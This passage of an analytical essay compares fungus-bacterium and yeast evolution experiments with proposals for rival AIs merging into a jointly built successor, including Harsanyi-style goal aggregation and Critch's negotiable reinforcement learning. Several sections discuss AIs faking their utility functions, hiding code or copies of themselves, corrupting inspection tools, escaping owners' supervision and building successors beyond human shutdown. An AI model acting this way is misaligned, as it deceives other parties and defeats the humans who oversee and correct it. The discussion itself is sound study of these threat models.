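The percentage of all spores that would grow into a new fungus with bacteria inside started at about 0.0006% (0.01% × 6.3%), or six spores in a million. It rose to an average of 4.4% by round seven and 14.0%, or about one spore in seven, by round ten. The best line, line 4, reached 25.3%.

These figures slightly overstate the improvement. The round-ten average covers the three best lines and the pool, not ten independent lines. The starting value of 6.3% also comes from a single injected fungus and may have been low by chance. When the team later injected the original bacterium into the original fungus again, an average of 39% of the bacteria-bearing spores germinated. The improvement is still large, but its size depends heavily on which starting value is used.

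Some of the harm to the fungus also remained. Spores with bacteria were more likely to germinate late. After about a month in storage, fewer than 5% of them could still germinate, even in the evolved pair, whereas spores without bacteria germinated about as well as before.

### Which partner adapted

A rise in the index doesn't show whether the fungus had changed, the bacterium, or both. To find out, the team took line 4 apart after the tenth round. They injected the evolved bacterium into the original fungus and the original bacterium into the evolved fungus, then compared how well the resulting spores germinated:

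| Fungus | Bacterium | Bacteria-bearing spores that germinated |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 39% ± 29% |
| Original | Evolved | 66% ± 17% |
| Evolved | Original | 88% ± 5% |
| Evolved | Evolved | 88% |

The evolved fungus did as well with a bacterium it had never housed as with the one it had evolved alongside. The evolved bacterium may have helped the original fungus somewhat, but each new pairing had three samples and the results varied widely, so the difference could be due to chance.

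DNA sequencing supports the same conclusion. Nine mutations became common in the fungus across four lines, four of them in line 4, but the team found none in the bacterium. The method could have missed large rearrangements, and nobody yet knows what the mutated fungal genes do in this symbiosis. The evolved spores also carried fewer bacteria. In the original pair, spores with many bacteria had germinated worst.

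The host's adaptation is a little surprising, because bacteria usually evolve faster than their hosts and have done so in comparable experiments on insects. Giger and colleagues suggest that the fungus could keep up because its threads contain many nuclei in a shared cytoplasm. Each nucleus can mutate when it divides, and different spores then receive different sets of nuclei.

People picked the partners in this union, carried out the injection and decided which offspring would survive, but they didn't design the solution. The sorting machine detected only whether a spore glowed, and nobody chose the mutations or specified that the fungus should carry fewer bacteria. A merger of AIs could be partly designed in the same way if its makers joined two systems and then kept whichever versions happened to work.

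### When the sorting stopped

The team also let the fungi reproduce without removing the bacteria-free spores. In the original pair, the share of spores with bacteria fell below one in 100,000 within a single round, so few that none would be expected in the next round's sample. In the evolved pair, the bacteria persisted for four to five rounds.

The evolved pair still failed, even though its spores germinated so well, mainly because most of its offspring had no bacteria. Suppose that 10% of an infected fungus's spores carry bacteria, that a bacteria-free fungus produces only bacteria-free spores, and that all spores grow equally well. The infected share then falls from 10% to 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% over four rounds, so even harmless bacteria would disappear. The team's model works the same way, with an added term for differences in germination, and it predicted the evolved pair's decline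 well.

In nature, a benefit to the host could replace the sorting machine in keeping the bacteria in the population. *Mycetohabitans* makes the raw material for rhizoxin, a toxin that protects its usual host from amoebae and small worms. All ten evolved lines contained rhizoxin by the seventh round, so the new host had gained the ability to produce it along with the bacterium. But the experiment didn't test whether the toxin would help the host enough to keep the bacteria in the population. The natural partnership also has a stronger safeguard. Its fungus cannot make spores without the bacteria, so it leaves no bacteria-free offspring to compete with those that carry them.

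### Snowflake yeast: a fast fraternal case

Relatives can also form a larger unit quickly. William Ratcliff's group at Georgia Tech studies snowflake yeast, whose daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after dividing and form branching clusters. Every day the researchers let the clusters settle in a tube and keep those that sink fastest, which favours large ones. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag et al., 2023) reports the results of 600 days of this selection, or about 3,000 generations. In the five lines that grew without using oxygen, clusters became about 20,000 times larger by volume. They were visible to the naked eye and each contained hundreds of thousands of cells. Lines that used oxygen stayed microscopic. In the large clusters, the cells had grown longer and their branches had become entangled, so a cluster held together even after many of the links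 between cells broke. The cells in each cluster were clones, so this case avoids the conflict between unrelated partners. It also required strict daily selection, and the clusters still lack the specialised tissues of an animal's body.

### How much the fast cases prove

The bacterium in Giger's experiment already lived in other strains of the same fungal species, and the new host already had a mutation that made it resistant to rhizoxin. For this reason, one referee in the published *Peer Review File* called the adaptation interesting but not surprising, and would have been more excited if *E. coli* had done it. The team replied that a starting index of a few in a million hardly suggested an easy match. Both points seem fair to me, since the pair was much better prepared than a random one but still needed strict selection.

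Less prepared pairs have mostly failed. Other groups have tried to put *E. coli* or photosynthetic bacteria in baker's yeast, and Giger and colleagues judge that none of these unions stayed stable under strict selection. In their replies to the referees, they single out an experiment in which each yeast cell was supposed to depend on *E. coli* for its energy, but there was sometimes only one bacterial genome for every 12 yeast genomes. Although this is one team's criticism of another's work, the ratio is hard to reconcile with that dependence and leaves open how most of the yeast cells got their energy.

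The host and setting matter as much as the bacterium. The same referee pointed to an experiment in which *E. coli* did evolve into a useful partner for an insect. The *E. coli* lived in a gut compartment, outside the insect's cells, and the insect already depended on related bacteria.

The speeds in this section apply only to unions that survived. Jeon's amoebae are famous because a few survived an infection that killed most of the others, and cultures in which every amoeba dies leave nothing to study. A union can integrate quickly and still be very unlikely to start. The archaeon's lineage went hundreds of millions of years before it acquired the mitochondrion.

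### Dependence without integration

One organism can depend on another for survival even if the two are not fully integrated, as Jeon's amoebae illustrate. The host dies without its bacteria, and *Macromolecules Involved in the Amoeba-Bacteria Symbiosis* (Jeon, 1992) describes the need as mutual. Yet the bacteria still live in their own sacs, and researchers can take them out and use them to infect another amoeba, so they remain more separate from their host than any mitochondrion is from its cell.

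The nitroplast is nearly the reverse case, since it is much better integrated but its alga can live without it in culture. So a host's dependence on a guest isn't a reliable sign of how well the guest is integrated.

Rival AIs could become dependent on each other just as quickly, and on purpose. Suppose one AI makes all the chips for both, the other runs all the power stations, and each lets its ability to do the other's job lapse. After a year or two, neither could do without the other. But each would still pursue its own goal and have a reason to rebuild the missing skill in secret. Their dependence would be easier to escape than an amoeba's dependence on its bacteria, because AIs, unlike amoebae, can plan to manage without their partners.

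## Two AIs build a third and hand over their resources

In *trade or merge?*, a short message to the SL4 mailing list, Dai (2008) proposed a merger that neither AI could back out of. The two AIs build a third, which pursues a compromise between their goals, and give it everything they own.

Dai started from two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce their contracts and miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs for as long as the merged company exists. Agency costs arise when people act for someone whose aims they don't fully share. For example, a manager may expand her department to raise her own salary, and the owners then have to pay someone to watch her.

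Two AIs have the same choice, but Dai thought merging would suit them much better than it suits companies. If they design the new AI to want exactly what they agreed on, it has no private aims that anyone needs to watch. They need to check it thoroughly only once, at the start, whereas trade would keep using up resources for as long as it continued.

The proposal has four steps:

1. The AIs agree on a goal for the new AI. In Dai's version it is a weighted average of their utility functions.
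2. They build the new AI together.
3. During construction, each checks that the new AI will in fact pursue the agreed goal.
4. They transfer all their information and physical assets to it.

If every step works, the two AIs merge more completely than the mitochondrion and its host did. The founders' old goals survive only as terms in one utility function, and neither founder has resources left to pursue its own goal separately. Dai does not estimate how long the bargaining, building and checking would take. The merger should outlast the threat that produced it, because the compromise is the successor's own goal. Most of the danger is therefore in checking the successor and handing over the resources.

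### Why a new AI may be easier to check

Dai thought that checking a new AI would be much easier than proving what code an existing one runs. He didn't say why, but a later question on the web forum LessWrong, *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, describes the difficulty. An AI can easily send another AI some code, but it is much harder to prove that it is running that code now, and harder still to prove that it will run the same code tomorrow. One answer on the forum treats this as an ordinary factual question that an inspector could investigate by attaching instruments to the AI's processor and reading its memory. But that would cover only the inspected machine, and the AI might have a second machine elsewhere or change its code after the inspector left.

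Tim Freeman, who also wrote on SL4, proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it runs. Suppose A wants to convince B that it runs a program S. A and B supervise the building of a new machine, A′, from the first component, and both see that it runs S. A then gives A′ all its resources and shuts down. B now knows that the machine it is dealing with runs S, because it saw A′ being made.

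This becomes Dai's merger if S pursues a goal that both AIs have agreed on, and B also gives its resources to A′ and shuts down. A′ is then their joint successor. The same technology would serve both purposes, but nobody has built it.

Two AIs that watch a third being built can confirm which program it runs, but not what the program will do. If the successor is a neural network, they could see every parameter and still not know what it would do with a power grid. In *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, Marcellino doubts that advanced AIs could prove things about each other's code, because the code is likely to be a neural network. Formal methods don't handle neural networks well, so the calculation may be too hard to carry out. In a reply on the same page, a commenter questions whether the most advanced AIs will still be neural networks.

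For ordinary programs, formal proof is becoming much easier. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reported that automated tools could prove that existing code met its specification in 96% of cases, up from 68% a year before. When the tools also had to write the program, they succeeded in 27% of cases in the programming language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. In all these tests, someone had already specified exactly what the program should do. Two AIs building a third would have to write such a specification for "pursues our joint goal", which could be harder than proving that the third AI meets it.

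Dai only makes a comparison, though, and it holds up well. With an existing AI, a rival has to find out both what code it runs and what that code will do. Founders who build an AI together know what code it runs. They can also choose a design whose behavior is easier to predict, though it may be less capable, whereas neither can choose how its rival was designed.

### From one merger to a single agent

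Dai suggested that, if the rest of his analysis was right, AIs might keep merging in this way until a whole society of them had voluntarily become a singleton, because that would get the most out of cooperation. Two months later, however, Dai (2008) wrote in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs that are rational by decision theory's standards may reject every rational successor but agree on an irrational one.

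Later mergers could also undo the terms of earlier ones. Suppose A wants lakes and B wants forests, and they merge into an AI that gives each goal a weight of one half. This AI then meets C, a powerful AI that wants forests and no lakes. Both expect a war to leave 10 lakes and 10 forests, and a second merger to leave no lakes and 30 forests. The merged AI scores the war at 10 (half of 10 plus half of 10) and the second merger at 15 (half of 0 plus half of 30), so it agrees to merge. If it and C have equal weight, the final AI gives forests a weight of 0.75 and lakes a weight of −0.25. The final AI therefore prefers fewer lakes, the opposite of A's original goal, even though each merger seemed good to the AIs that made it.

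A could guard against this by insisting, in the first merger, that the successor refuse any later deal that would reduce the number of lakes. B might object, since the clause would also block deals that produced many more forests. An AI therefore has to consider both its current partner and whom its successor might meet.

### If each AI rewrites its own goals

Some minds might be unable to merge by building a successor. Dai suggested that they could instead modify themselves to pursue the same combined utility function. A and B would remain separate machines but share one goal, like copies of an AI whose goal concerns the world and not the copy itself. They could still interfere with each other if they knew different facts.

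Dai thought that building a third AI and handing over resources to it would work as well as merging, provided that someone could verify and enforce the agreement. A trusted third party might do this. Among ten AIs, for example, eight could inspect the two that were changing their goals. But as the AIs combined, there would be fewer outsiders, and none once only two groups were left. Dai therefore thought the process might stop at two groups, before producing a singleton.

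Freeman's construction suggests a way past this point. A could rebuild itself with the combined goal while B watched, and B could then do the same while A's replacement watched. Going first need not be very risky for A, because its replacement could act on A's old goal until it had seen B rebuild itself, and only then switch to the combined goal.

An AI has reason to change its goal only if other agents will then treat it so much better that the change serves its old goal overall. If A wants lakes, it judges any new goal by how many lakes would result, and keeping its old goal normally produces more. Changing goals can produce more only if A's neighbours can see the change and are powerful enough to affect the number of lakes. An AI that already dominates everything around it has no such reason to change its goal.

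Rival AIs would therefore gain from having goals that others can observe. An AI might simplify its code to make its goals easier to read. If it didn't want to expose all its code, it could let a program examine the code and report only the utility function. Once some AIs revealed their goals, the rest would come under pressure to follow, because an AI that refused would seem to have something to hide.

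A would serve its old goal even better if everyone believed that it had changed when it hadn't. It could show its neighbours a false utility function. It could also hide code in itself that would restore the old goal years later, and then sincerely change its goal. The changed A would not want the old goal restored, so the hidden code would have to work against its will, like a computer virus. A would then have to search its own code for traps left by its former self, and it couldn't fully trust its memory of having left none. B would have the same worry about A. This searching uses resources and makes the change less valuable to both.

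The hidden sterility genes in plants pose a similar hazard, though they weren't hidden on purpose. A jointly built successor is safer in this respect than a rewritten AI because no earlier self had sole access to it. Either founder might still try to hide something in it during construction.

### An AI that humans can shut down

Dai returned to the subject in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. He expected AIs to coordinate more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by merging. He drew two conclusions from this about human safety.

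The first was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could live well for a long time if robots used the same laws among themselves as they used with humans. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace with each other, so trying to protect humans by preserving today's legal institutions would probably be futile.

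Dai also concluded that a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that was not corrigible or was corrigible in a different way. Suppose humans can shut down A but not B. If they can also shut down the successor, B's goals would depend on people B never agreed to obey. If they can't, A has helped build a successor beyond human control, which a corrigible AI should not do. If merging is a large advantage, corrigible AIs might then lose to AIs that humans can't control.

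The humans who control A might get around this by joining the negotiations and giving up their power to shut A down in return for some weight in the successor's goal. The merger would then depend on their consent as well as on A's design. But they would have good reason to refuse, because they would give up their main safeguard before anyone had seen the successor run.

### Who hands over first

Once the successor exists, A and B still have to give it their resources. If A goes first, B may be tempted to keep all of its own, because the successor would already be using A's resources to work partly for B's goal.

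The founders can remove this temptation by making the successor's goal depend on who has paid in:

| A hands over | B hands over | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pursues the joint goal with all the resources |
| Yes | No | Acts as A would have acted, with A's resources |
| No | Yes | Acts as B would have acted, with B's resources |
| No | No | Has nothing to act with |

With this program, A loses little or nothing by going first, because if B doesn't follow, the successor is just A in a new machine. B gains nothing by holding out, because it gets a rival instead of a partner. Both also have a reason to complete the deal, provided they chose terms that each preferred to going on as before.

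The two AIs could also hand over their resources in small batches, each waiting for the other's last batch before sending the next. A cheat could still gain one batch, so the conditional program is the better protection. Some permissions from outsiders, or duties towards them, may only pass to the successor whole, so they can't move in batches. If the two AIs are far apart, the successor also needs a rule for how long to wait before deciding that B has refused.

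The second and third rows of the table create a problem because B inspects the successor. To act exactly as A would have acted, the successor must contain A's way of making decisions, so A would reveal to a possible enemy how it fights before knowing whether there would be peace. If A sealed that part of the program, B couldn't tell what else was in it. The successor could instead return A's resources if B failed to hand over its own. But then A would have to remain in storage until B had finished, and B would want proof that the successor had deleted A afterwards.

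### Assets held back

The table also assumes that everyone can tell whether a founder has handed over all its resources. Suppose B transfers 95% of what it has and hides the rest, together with a copy of itself. The successor can count only what it receives, so it would give B's goal the full agreed weight while the hidden copy kept working for that goal alone.

Large assets are the easier part of the problem, since a chip factory or a power station is hard to hide, but a stored copy of an AI might be on almost any computer. In this respect, AIs may find it harder than humans to keep agreements. Other people can usually find and punish a person, who has only one body, but a program that can copy itself can be stored in many places.

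A hidden copy with a small reserve of resources might never achieve much, because the successor would control nearly everything else. The founders could also agree in advance that if the successor ever found a reserve, it would give less weight to the goal the reserve was meant to serve. How well this penalty deters cheating depends on how likely the successor is to find the reserve and on what the copy could achieve before then.

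Even an AI that meant to keep the deal might hold back some resources in case its partner did the same. If both did, two small reserves could survive the merger, each still serving one founder's original goal, and the merger would look more complete from outside than it was.

### Tools that one side has corrupted

Joint inspection works only if the inspection tools are reliable. Two AIs building a successor need chips, measuring instruments and a compiler, which turns readable code into machine instructions. If B has tampered with the compiler, both AIs may read exactly the code they agreed on while the machine runs something else. B could also tamper with the instruments so that A sees the expected readings from an altered chip.

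An advanced AI would probably have the skill for this. *Provably safe systems* (2023) predicts that every artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad, human-like abilities, will be able to hack as well as the best human hackers. The danger would be greater after a war, because each side might already have spent years trying to get into the other's factories and software.

Each AI can defend itself by bringing its own tools and accepting the successor only if both sets give the same result. B would then have to corrupt A's tools as well as its own. The AIs could also build their more complicated tools from parts simple enough for both to check directly. Both methods slow the merger down, and neither helps if B corrupted A's tools long ago without A noticing.

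More intelligence would not necessarily make this problem easier, because a more capable AI is better at both detecting tricks and inventing them, and nobody knows which skill would improve faster. If detection does, Dai's proposal is plausible even between recent enemies, but if deception does, the parties would be more likely to keep their own forces and trade cautiously.

### Systems with different owners

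Another objection is that AIs with different owners have no reason to be transparent to each other. A company has strong reason to inspect its own AI, probably using other AIs for much of the work, but very little reason to let a competitor's AI do the same. The methods that AIs might use to build trust would also help their overseers. If B can search A's code for hidden plans, so can A's owner. If the AIs negotiate by message, the owner can read the messages or even pose as an AI and ask about the plan.

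This assumes that owners can supervise their AIs effectively. An AI much more capable than the tools used to inspect it might evade them, although developers could also use AI to improve the tools. Without good supervision, the AI might not follow its owner's wish for secrecy.

Secrecy is also less of an obstacle to building a successor than it seems. In Dai's version, the founders mainly have to inspect the new AI rather than each other, so they could keep most of their own code private, except for any they needed to put in the successor as a fallback. They could also negotiate through separate programs in a sealed environment that released only the final terms.

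Whether the objection applies after a war depends on who controls the AIs. If their owners still do, the owners would have to approve the merger, and each would need to trust both its own AI and the successor, which would bring back some of the agency costs the proposal was meant to avoid. If the AIs have escaped their owners' control, no owner can forbid the inspection, but each AI still has its own reason to hide weaknesses from a recent enemy.

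## Combining two sets of goals: paperclips, staples and a locked safe

Before two AIs can build a successor, they have to agree on what it should want. Dai's method was the weighted sum U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂, and a theorem from welfare economics seems to make this the only reasonable choice. But Dai also described two cases in which rational AIs would reject it, one where they want things they can't share and another where they disagree about the facts.

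### The case for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He wanted to know how a society should rank policies, given how its members rank them. If the successor takes the place of society and the founders take the place of its members, the assumptions are these:

1. Each founder ranks gambles by expected utility.
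2. The successor also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every founder finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the successor. If at least one founder also finds it strictly better, so does the successor.

It follows that the successor must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the proof with two people and some fruit, and its core is short. Suppose the successor can grant A's wish, B's wish, both or neither, and each founder cares only about its own wish. There are two ways to use a fair coin. The successor could grant both wishes on heads and neither on tails, or it could grant only A's wish on heads and only B's on tails. Each founder has a 50% chance of getting its wish either way, so both are indifferent, and by the third assumption the successor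 must be indifferent too. If V is the successor's utility and granting neither wish counts as 0, then

½·V(both) = ½·V(A's wish only) + ½·V(B's wish only)

and V(both) is the sum of the other two. The weights are simply how much the successor values each wish on its own.

These weights are meaningful only if each AI's utilities are on a fixed scale. Multiplying all of an AI's utilities by ten changes none of its choices but makes its goal count ten times as much in the sum. One remedy is to set each AI's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, credit a formula of this kind to the economist Edi Karni, among others.

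Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* reviews a long dispute about whether utilities of this kind measure well-being, and so whether Harsanyi had really defended utilitarianism. Two AIs can ignore this dispute, because each aims to get weight for its own utility function, whatever that function measures.

### Sixty per cent of the universe

In Dai's first case, one AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the reachable universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they ruin each other in a war or take half the universe each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

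Suppose they build a successor with w = ½, and it could reach the paperclip goal with probability 0.90 and the staple goal with probability 0.91. Trying for paperclips is worth ½ × 0.90 = 0.450 to it, and trying for staples is worth ½ × 0.91 = 0.455. It therefore tries only for staples, although the two goals have equal weight and almost equal chances of success. If the paperclip AI can work this out beforehand, it will refuse to merge.

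Changing the weight doesn't help. With slightly more weight on paperclips, the successor pursues only paperclips, so the staple AI refuses instead. At w ≈ 0.503 the two goals tie, and the successor is indifferent between tossing a coin and not tossing it. It can never strictly prefer the toss, because the expected utility of a 50/50 gamble is the average of its two outcomes' utilities, which can't exceed both. Both founders might accept a successor that did prefer the toss, but it would be irrational by the standards of decision theory, as Dai pointed out.

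The difficulty depends on the shape of the goals. The table shows how much of the universe becomes paperclips at three weights, if both items are equally easy to make and both AIs value their shares in the same way:

| How each AI values its share | w = 0.49 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing at 60% | 40% or less | Tie between the two goals | 60% or more |
| In proportion to the share | 0% | Any split | 100% |
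| By the square root of the share | 48% | 50% | 52% |

If each extra galaxy is worth less than the last, as in the bottom row, a weighted sum gives each side a share that changes smoothly with its weight. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies, a tiny change in weight can move the whole universe from one side to the other. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that such ties disappear. This would work for proportional goals, because a slight curve is enough to make the successor split the universe, but not for Dai's AIs, neither of which gets any value from a share below 60%.

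### Tossing a coin before the merger

A better fix for Dai's case is to toss the coin before building the successor. The founders must first put their resources under joint control, to prevent the loser from withdrawing its resources after the toss. They then toss a coin that both trust and build an AI that pursues only the winner's goal. With the numbers above, the paperclip AI has a 0.450 chance of success and the staple AI a 0.455 chance. The successor is an ordinary maximiser because the toss is settled before it is built.

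The two AIs can arrange a fair coin flip without much difficulty. Each picks heads or tails at random and seals its choice, then both reveal their choices. Paperclips win if the choices match; otherwise staples win. An AI that refuses to reveal its choice loses. The odds are even as long as at least one of the AIs chose at random.

Instead of choosing between whole goals, the founders could also bargain over a set of possible weights and the odds of each, then draw one weight for the successor to use. If neither founder knows in advance which goal will be easier to achieve, they may not need to flip a coin. The successor will pursue whichever goal turns out to be easier, so a founder who thinks its own goal is as likely as the other to be the easier one already has an even chance.

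The coin toss has features of both merger and absorption. The founders agree on a compromise, but the AI they build has w equal to 1 or 0, as it would after an absorption. Someone who examined only the surviving AI couldn't tell whether its rival had lost a war or a coin toss. The chance to win was fair value for the losing AI's resources, but none of its goal survives the toss.

Dai thought that an AI should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50% chance of success. The odds an AI should accept depend on what it could expect from a war. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would reach its goal 30% of the time and the staple AI 50% of the time, and that the remaining 20% of wars would ruin both. Suppose also that the successor would succeed 90% of the time with either goal. If p is the chance that the toss favours paperclips, the paperclip AI needs 0.9p to be at least 0.3, so p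 must be at least 33%. The staple AI needs 0.9(1 − p) to be at least 0.5, so p can be at most 44%. Both gain if p is between those limits, but the staple AI would refuse an even coin.

Dai's figure is right if the two sides are evenly matched and a war would seldom ruin both. If each would win 45% of the time, only a fair coin satisfies both. If a war would ruin both 60% of the time and each would win 20% of the time, both should accept any coin that gives each side a chance between 22% and 78%, so they still have to bargain over the odds.

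No coin toss is acceptable to both sides if each is too confident of winning a war. If each puts its chance of winning at 60%, each needs a 67% chance of winning the toss, but the two chances can't add up to more than 100%. The sides then fail to agree because they disagree about facts, which a coin toss doesn't settle, rather than because their goals differ.

### A safe and two guesses

Dai's other case isolates this kind of disagreement. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock, and the next day they can try combinations for $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of $1 at 2. Each is 90% confident in its guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs started with different beliefs.

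If they stay separate, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than 2, so both try. If they instead merge overnight, the merged AI averages their beliefs. If neither AI gave the other's guess any chance, the merged AI thinks each guess is (0.9 + 0) ÷ 2 = 45% likely to be right. Trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so it tries neither. Even if each AI had put its remaining 10% on the other's guess, trying one would be worth only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

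Both founders can foresee this. Each expects 2.7 if they stay apart and 2 if they merge, so both refuse to merge. Unlike the paperclip case, this one doesn't depend on all-or-nothing goals. Dai concluded that standard decision theory suits individuals, but an AI made by a merger may have to represent the beliefs and interests of a group.

The two gambles in the proof of Harsanyi's theorem were equally good for both founders only because everyone agreed that the coin was fair. Suppose the successor decides by the colour of a light instead, and A thinks red is 90% likely while B thinks green is 90% likely. Granting A's wish on red and B's on green gives each founder, by its own estimate, a 90% chance. Granting both wishes on red and neither on green gives A 90% but B only 10%. The two gambles are no longer equally good for B, so the proof fails. This can't happen in Harsanyi's setting, because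 the probabilities are given, as they are in roulette. His theorems fail when people hold different probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato treat this as a serious objection to using them at all.

### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Critch worked out what should replace the fixed weighted sum. He looked for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, present the same result and test it. At each step, the merged agent has to choose the action a that maximises

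w·P₁(o)·E₁[U₁ | o, a] + (1 − w)·P₂(o)·E₂[U₂ | o, a]

Here o is everything the agent has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first party's original beliefs, allowing for the agent's own actions, and E₁ is an expected value calculated with the first party's beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are defined the same way for the second party.

Under this formula, unlike the ordinary weighted sum, the agent judges each party's goal by that party's own beliefs and moves weight towards the party that predicted the observations better. Suppose both parties start with a weight of 0.5, and an event happens that the first thought 90% likely and the second 10% likely. Multiplying each weight by the probability that party gave the event gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Dividing each product by their total gives effective weights of 0.9 and 0.1. After a second event with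 the same forecasts, the first party's weight rises to 0.988.

Both parties want this arrangement when they sign because each thinks it is making a good bet. The first thinks its weight has a 90% chance of being 0.9 and a 10% chance of being 0.1, an average of 0.82. If the second party gives itself the same odds, it also expects an average of 0.82. They can't both be right, since the weights always add up to 1.

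Critch illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. They don't care what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An equal split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

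A robot with fixed weights can't do this. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If her weight is below one-third, Bob gets the whole cake, and between those limits they share. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, the robot could let the colour decide between sharing the cake and giving it all to one person, but the other person would never get more than half. With Critch's formula and equal starting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so she gets all of it. If each had been only 60% sure of their predicted colour, her weight would have risen to 0.6 and they would have shared the cake.

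Desai and colleagues built a small agent of this kind and put it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid it crossed one square at a time. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping to a different square. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. Under the second party's beliefs, eight straight successes had a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If the two parties started with equal weights, that record alone would raise the first party's weight to about 86%. On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once.

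This demonstration uses a toy problem with two beliefs that the researchers wrote in by hand. It shows that the rule can run, but not that anyone could extract beliefs and goals from two advanced AIs and combine them this way.

### Who gets what is in the safe

Keeping each founder's beliefs attached to its own goals solves the safe example only if the contents go to the founder whose guess opens the safe. Suppose the successor spends $1 from each founder's share, tries both guesses and uses the contents for the goal of whichever founder was right. By its own beliefs, each founder expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, the same as if it had acted alone. If the successor instead divided the contents equally and each half was worth 1.5, each founder would expect at most 1.5 and would prefer to keep its dollar.

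Dai's founders refuse the averaged successor only because their goals are separate. If both AIs wanted the safe's contents for the same purpose, it would make no difference who received them, and U₁ and U₂ would be the same function. Before anyone tried the lock, Critch's formula would then give the same answer as averaging their beliefs, so the successor would try neither guess. The founders would have no reason to refuse, because each would care about both dollars, which are worth 4 together if nobody spends them. If both AIs tried their guesses separately, each would expect at most 3 in total, because it would think the other's dollar almost certainly wasted.

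The solution for separate goals, trying both guesses, yields at most 3 for the two AIs together, because at most one guess can be right. Keeping both dollars yields 4. If the two AIs' utilities count equally, the plan therefore loses overall whether or not a guess is right, yet both founders prefer it when they sign. Mongin and Pivato describe the general conflict. When a group's members assign different probabilities, the group generally can't both respect what they want before they know the outcome and judge outcomes by a single set of beliefs. Critch's agent respects what the members want beforehand, while Dai's averaging AI uses a single set of beliefs.

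Some economists think that a group should follow a single set of beliefs. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference. This seems reasonable for a government, which can overrule its citizens' mistakes. But two AIs deciding whether to merge have nobody above them, and either can refuse if it expects, based on its own beliefs, to lose from the merger.

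A simpler solution might be for the AIs to talk first. Each knows that another capable AI has studied the lock and reached a different answer, which is some evidence that its own guess is wrong. Trying a guess is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above two-thirds, because ⅔ × 3 = 2. If each AI lowered its confidence from 90% to 60%, neither would try its guess, and both would accept the averaging successor. Critch's result assumes that the parties have already talked, know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

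That is a strong assumption for recent enemies. An AI that had secretly seen part of the combination would be eager to bet on it, which should make the other suspicious. Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information. He also notes that parties may misstate their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. The founders would therefore have to verify each other's beliefs as well as their goals. Because the successor needs both sets of beliefs to do its calculations, each founder would also have to put its beliefs into a machine that the other can inspect.

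### Disagreement inside the merged agent

Critch proved that a successor built to his formula behaves as well as possible for an ordinary maximiser facing an imaginary problem, so it isn't irrational in the way Dai feared. In this problem, someone has flipped a coin, weighted by w, and hidden the result. The coin picks one party, whose beliefs describe the world and whose goal is the right one to pursue. The agent updates its estimate of how the coin landed as observations come in.

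The coin is a mathematical fiction, and Critch acknowledges that many people would object to mixing what is true with what is worth wanting. The color of the cake has no bearing on whether Alice deserves it. But the agent has to behave this way, or the two parties would miss a bet that both would like to make. He suggests that if a person's mind worked this way, the shift in weight might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

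This makes the merger less complete than a single utility function would. The successor is one decision-maker, but it has no shared view of the facts. It contains two sets of beliefs, each tied to its own goal, and a running score of which has predicted better. If the founders disagree about something the successor will never observe, such as what lies beyond the reach of its telescopes, the score doesn't resolve the disagreement, and both views can persist indefinitely.

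When the founders' predictions do differ, one goal may gradually take over, because the new weights apply to every later decision, not only to the subject of the bet. Suppose A gave its combination a 90% chance of opening the safe, B gave it one chance in a thousand, and it works. If their weights were equal before the bet, A's share rises to 0.9 ÷ 0.901, or about 99.9%, of the successor's whole goal. The founders could cap such shifts, but each would then give up bets it expected to win. A merger that begins with equal weights could therefore end close to an absorption, without fighting or cheating, because one founder's predictions about locks were less accurate.

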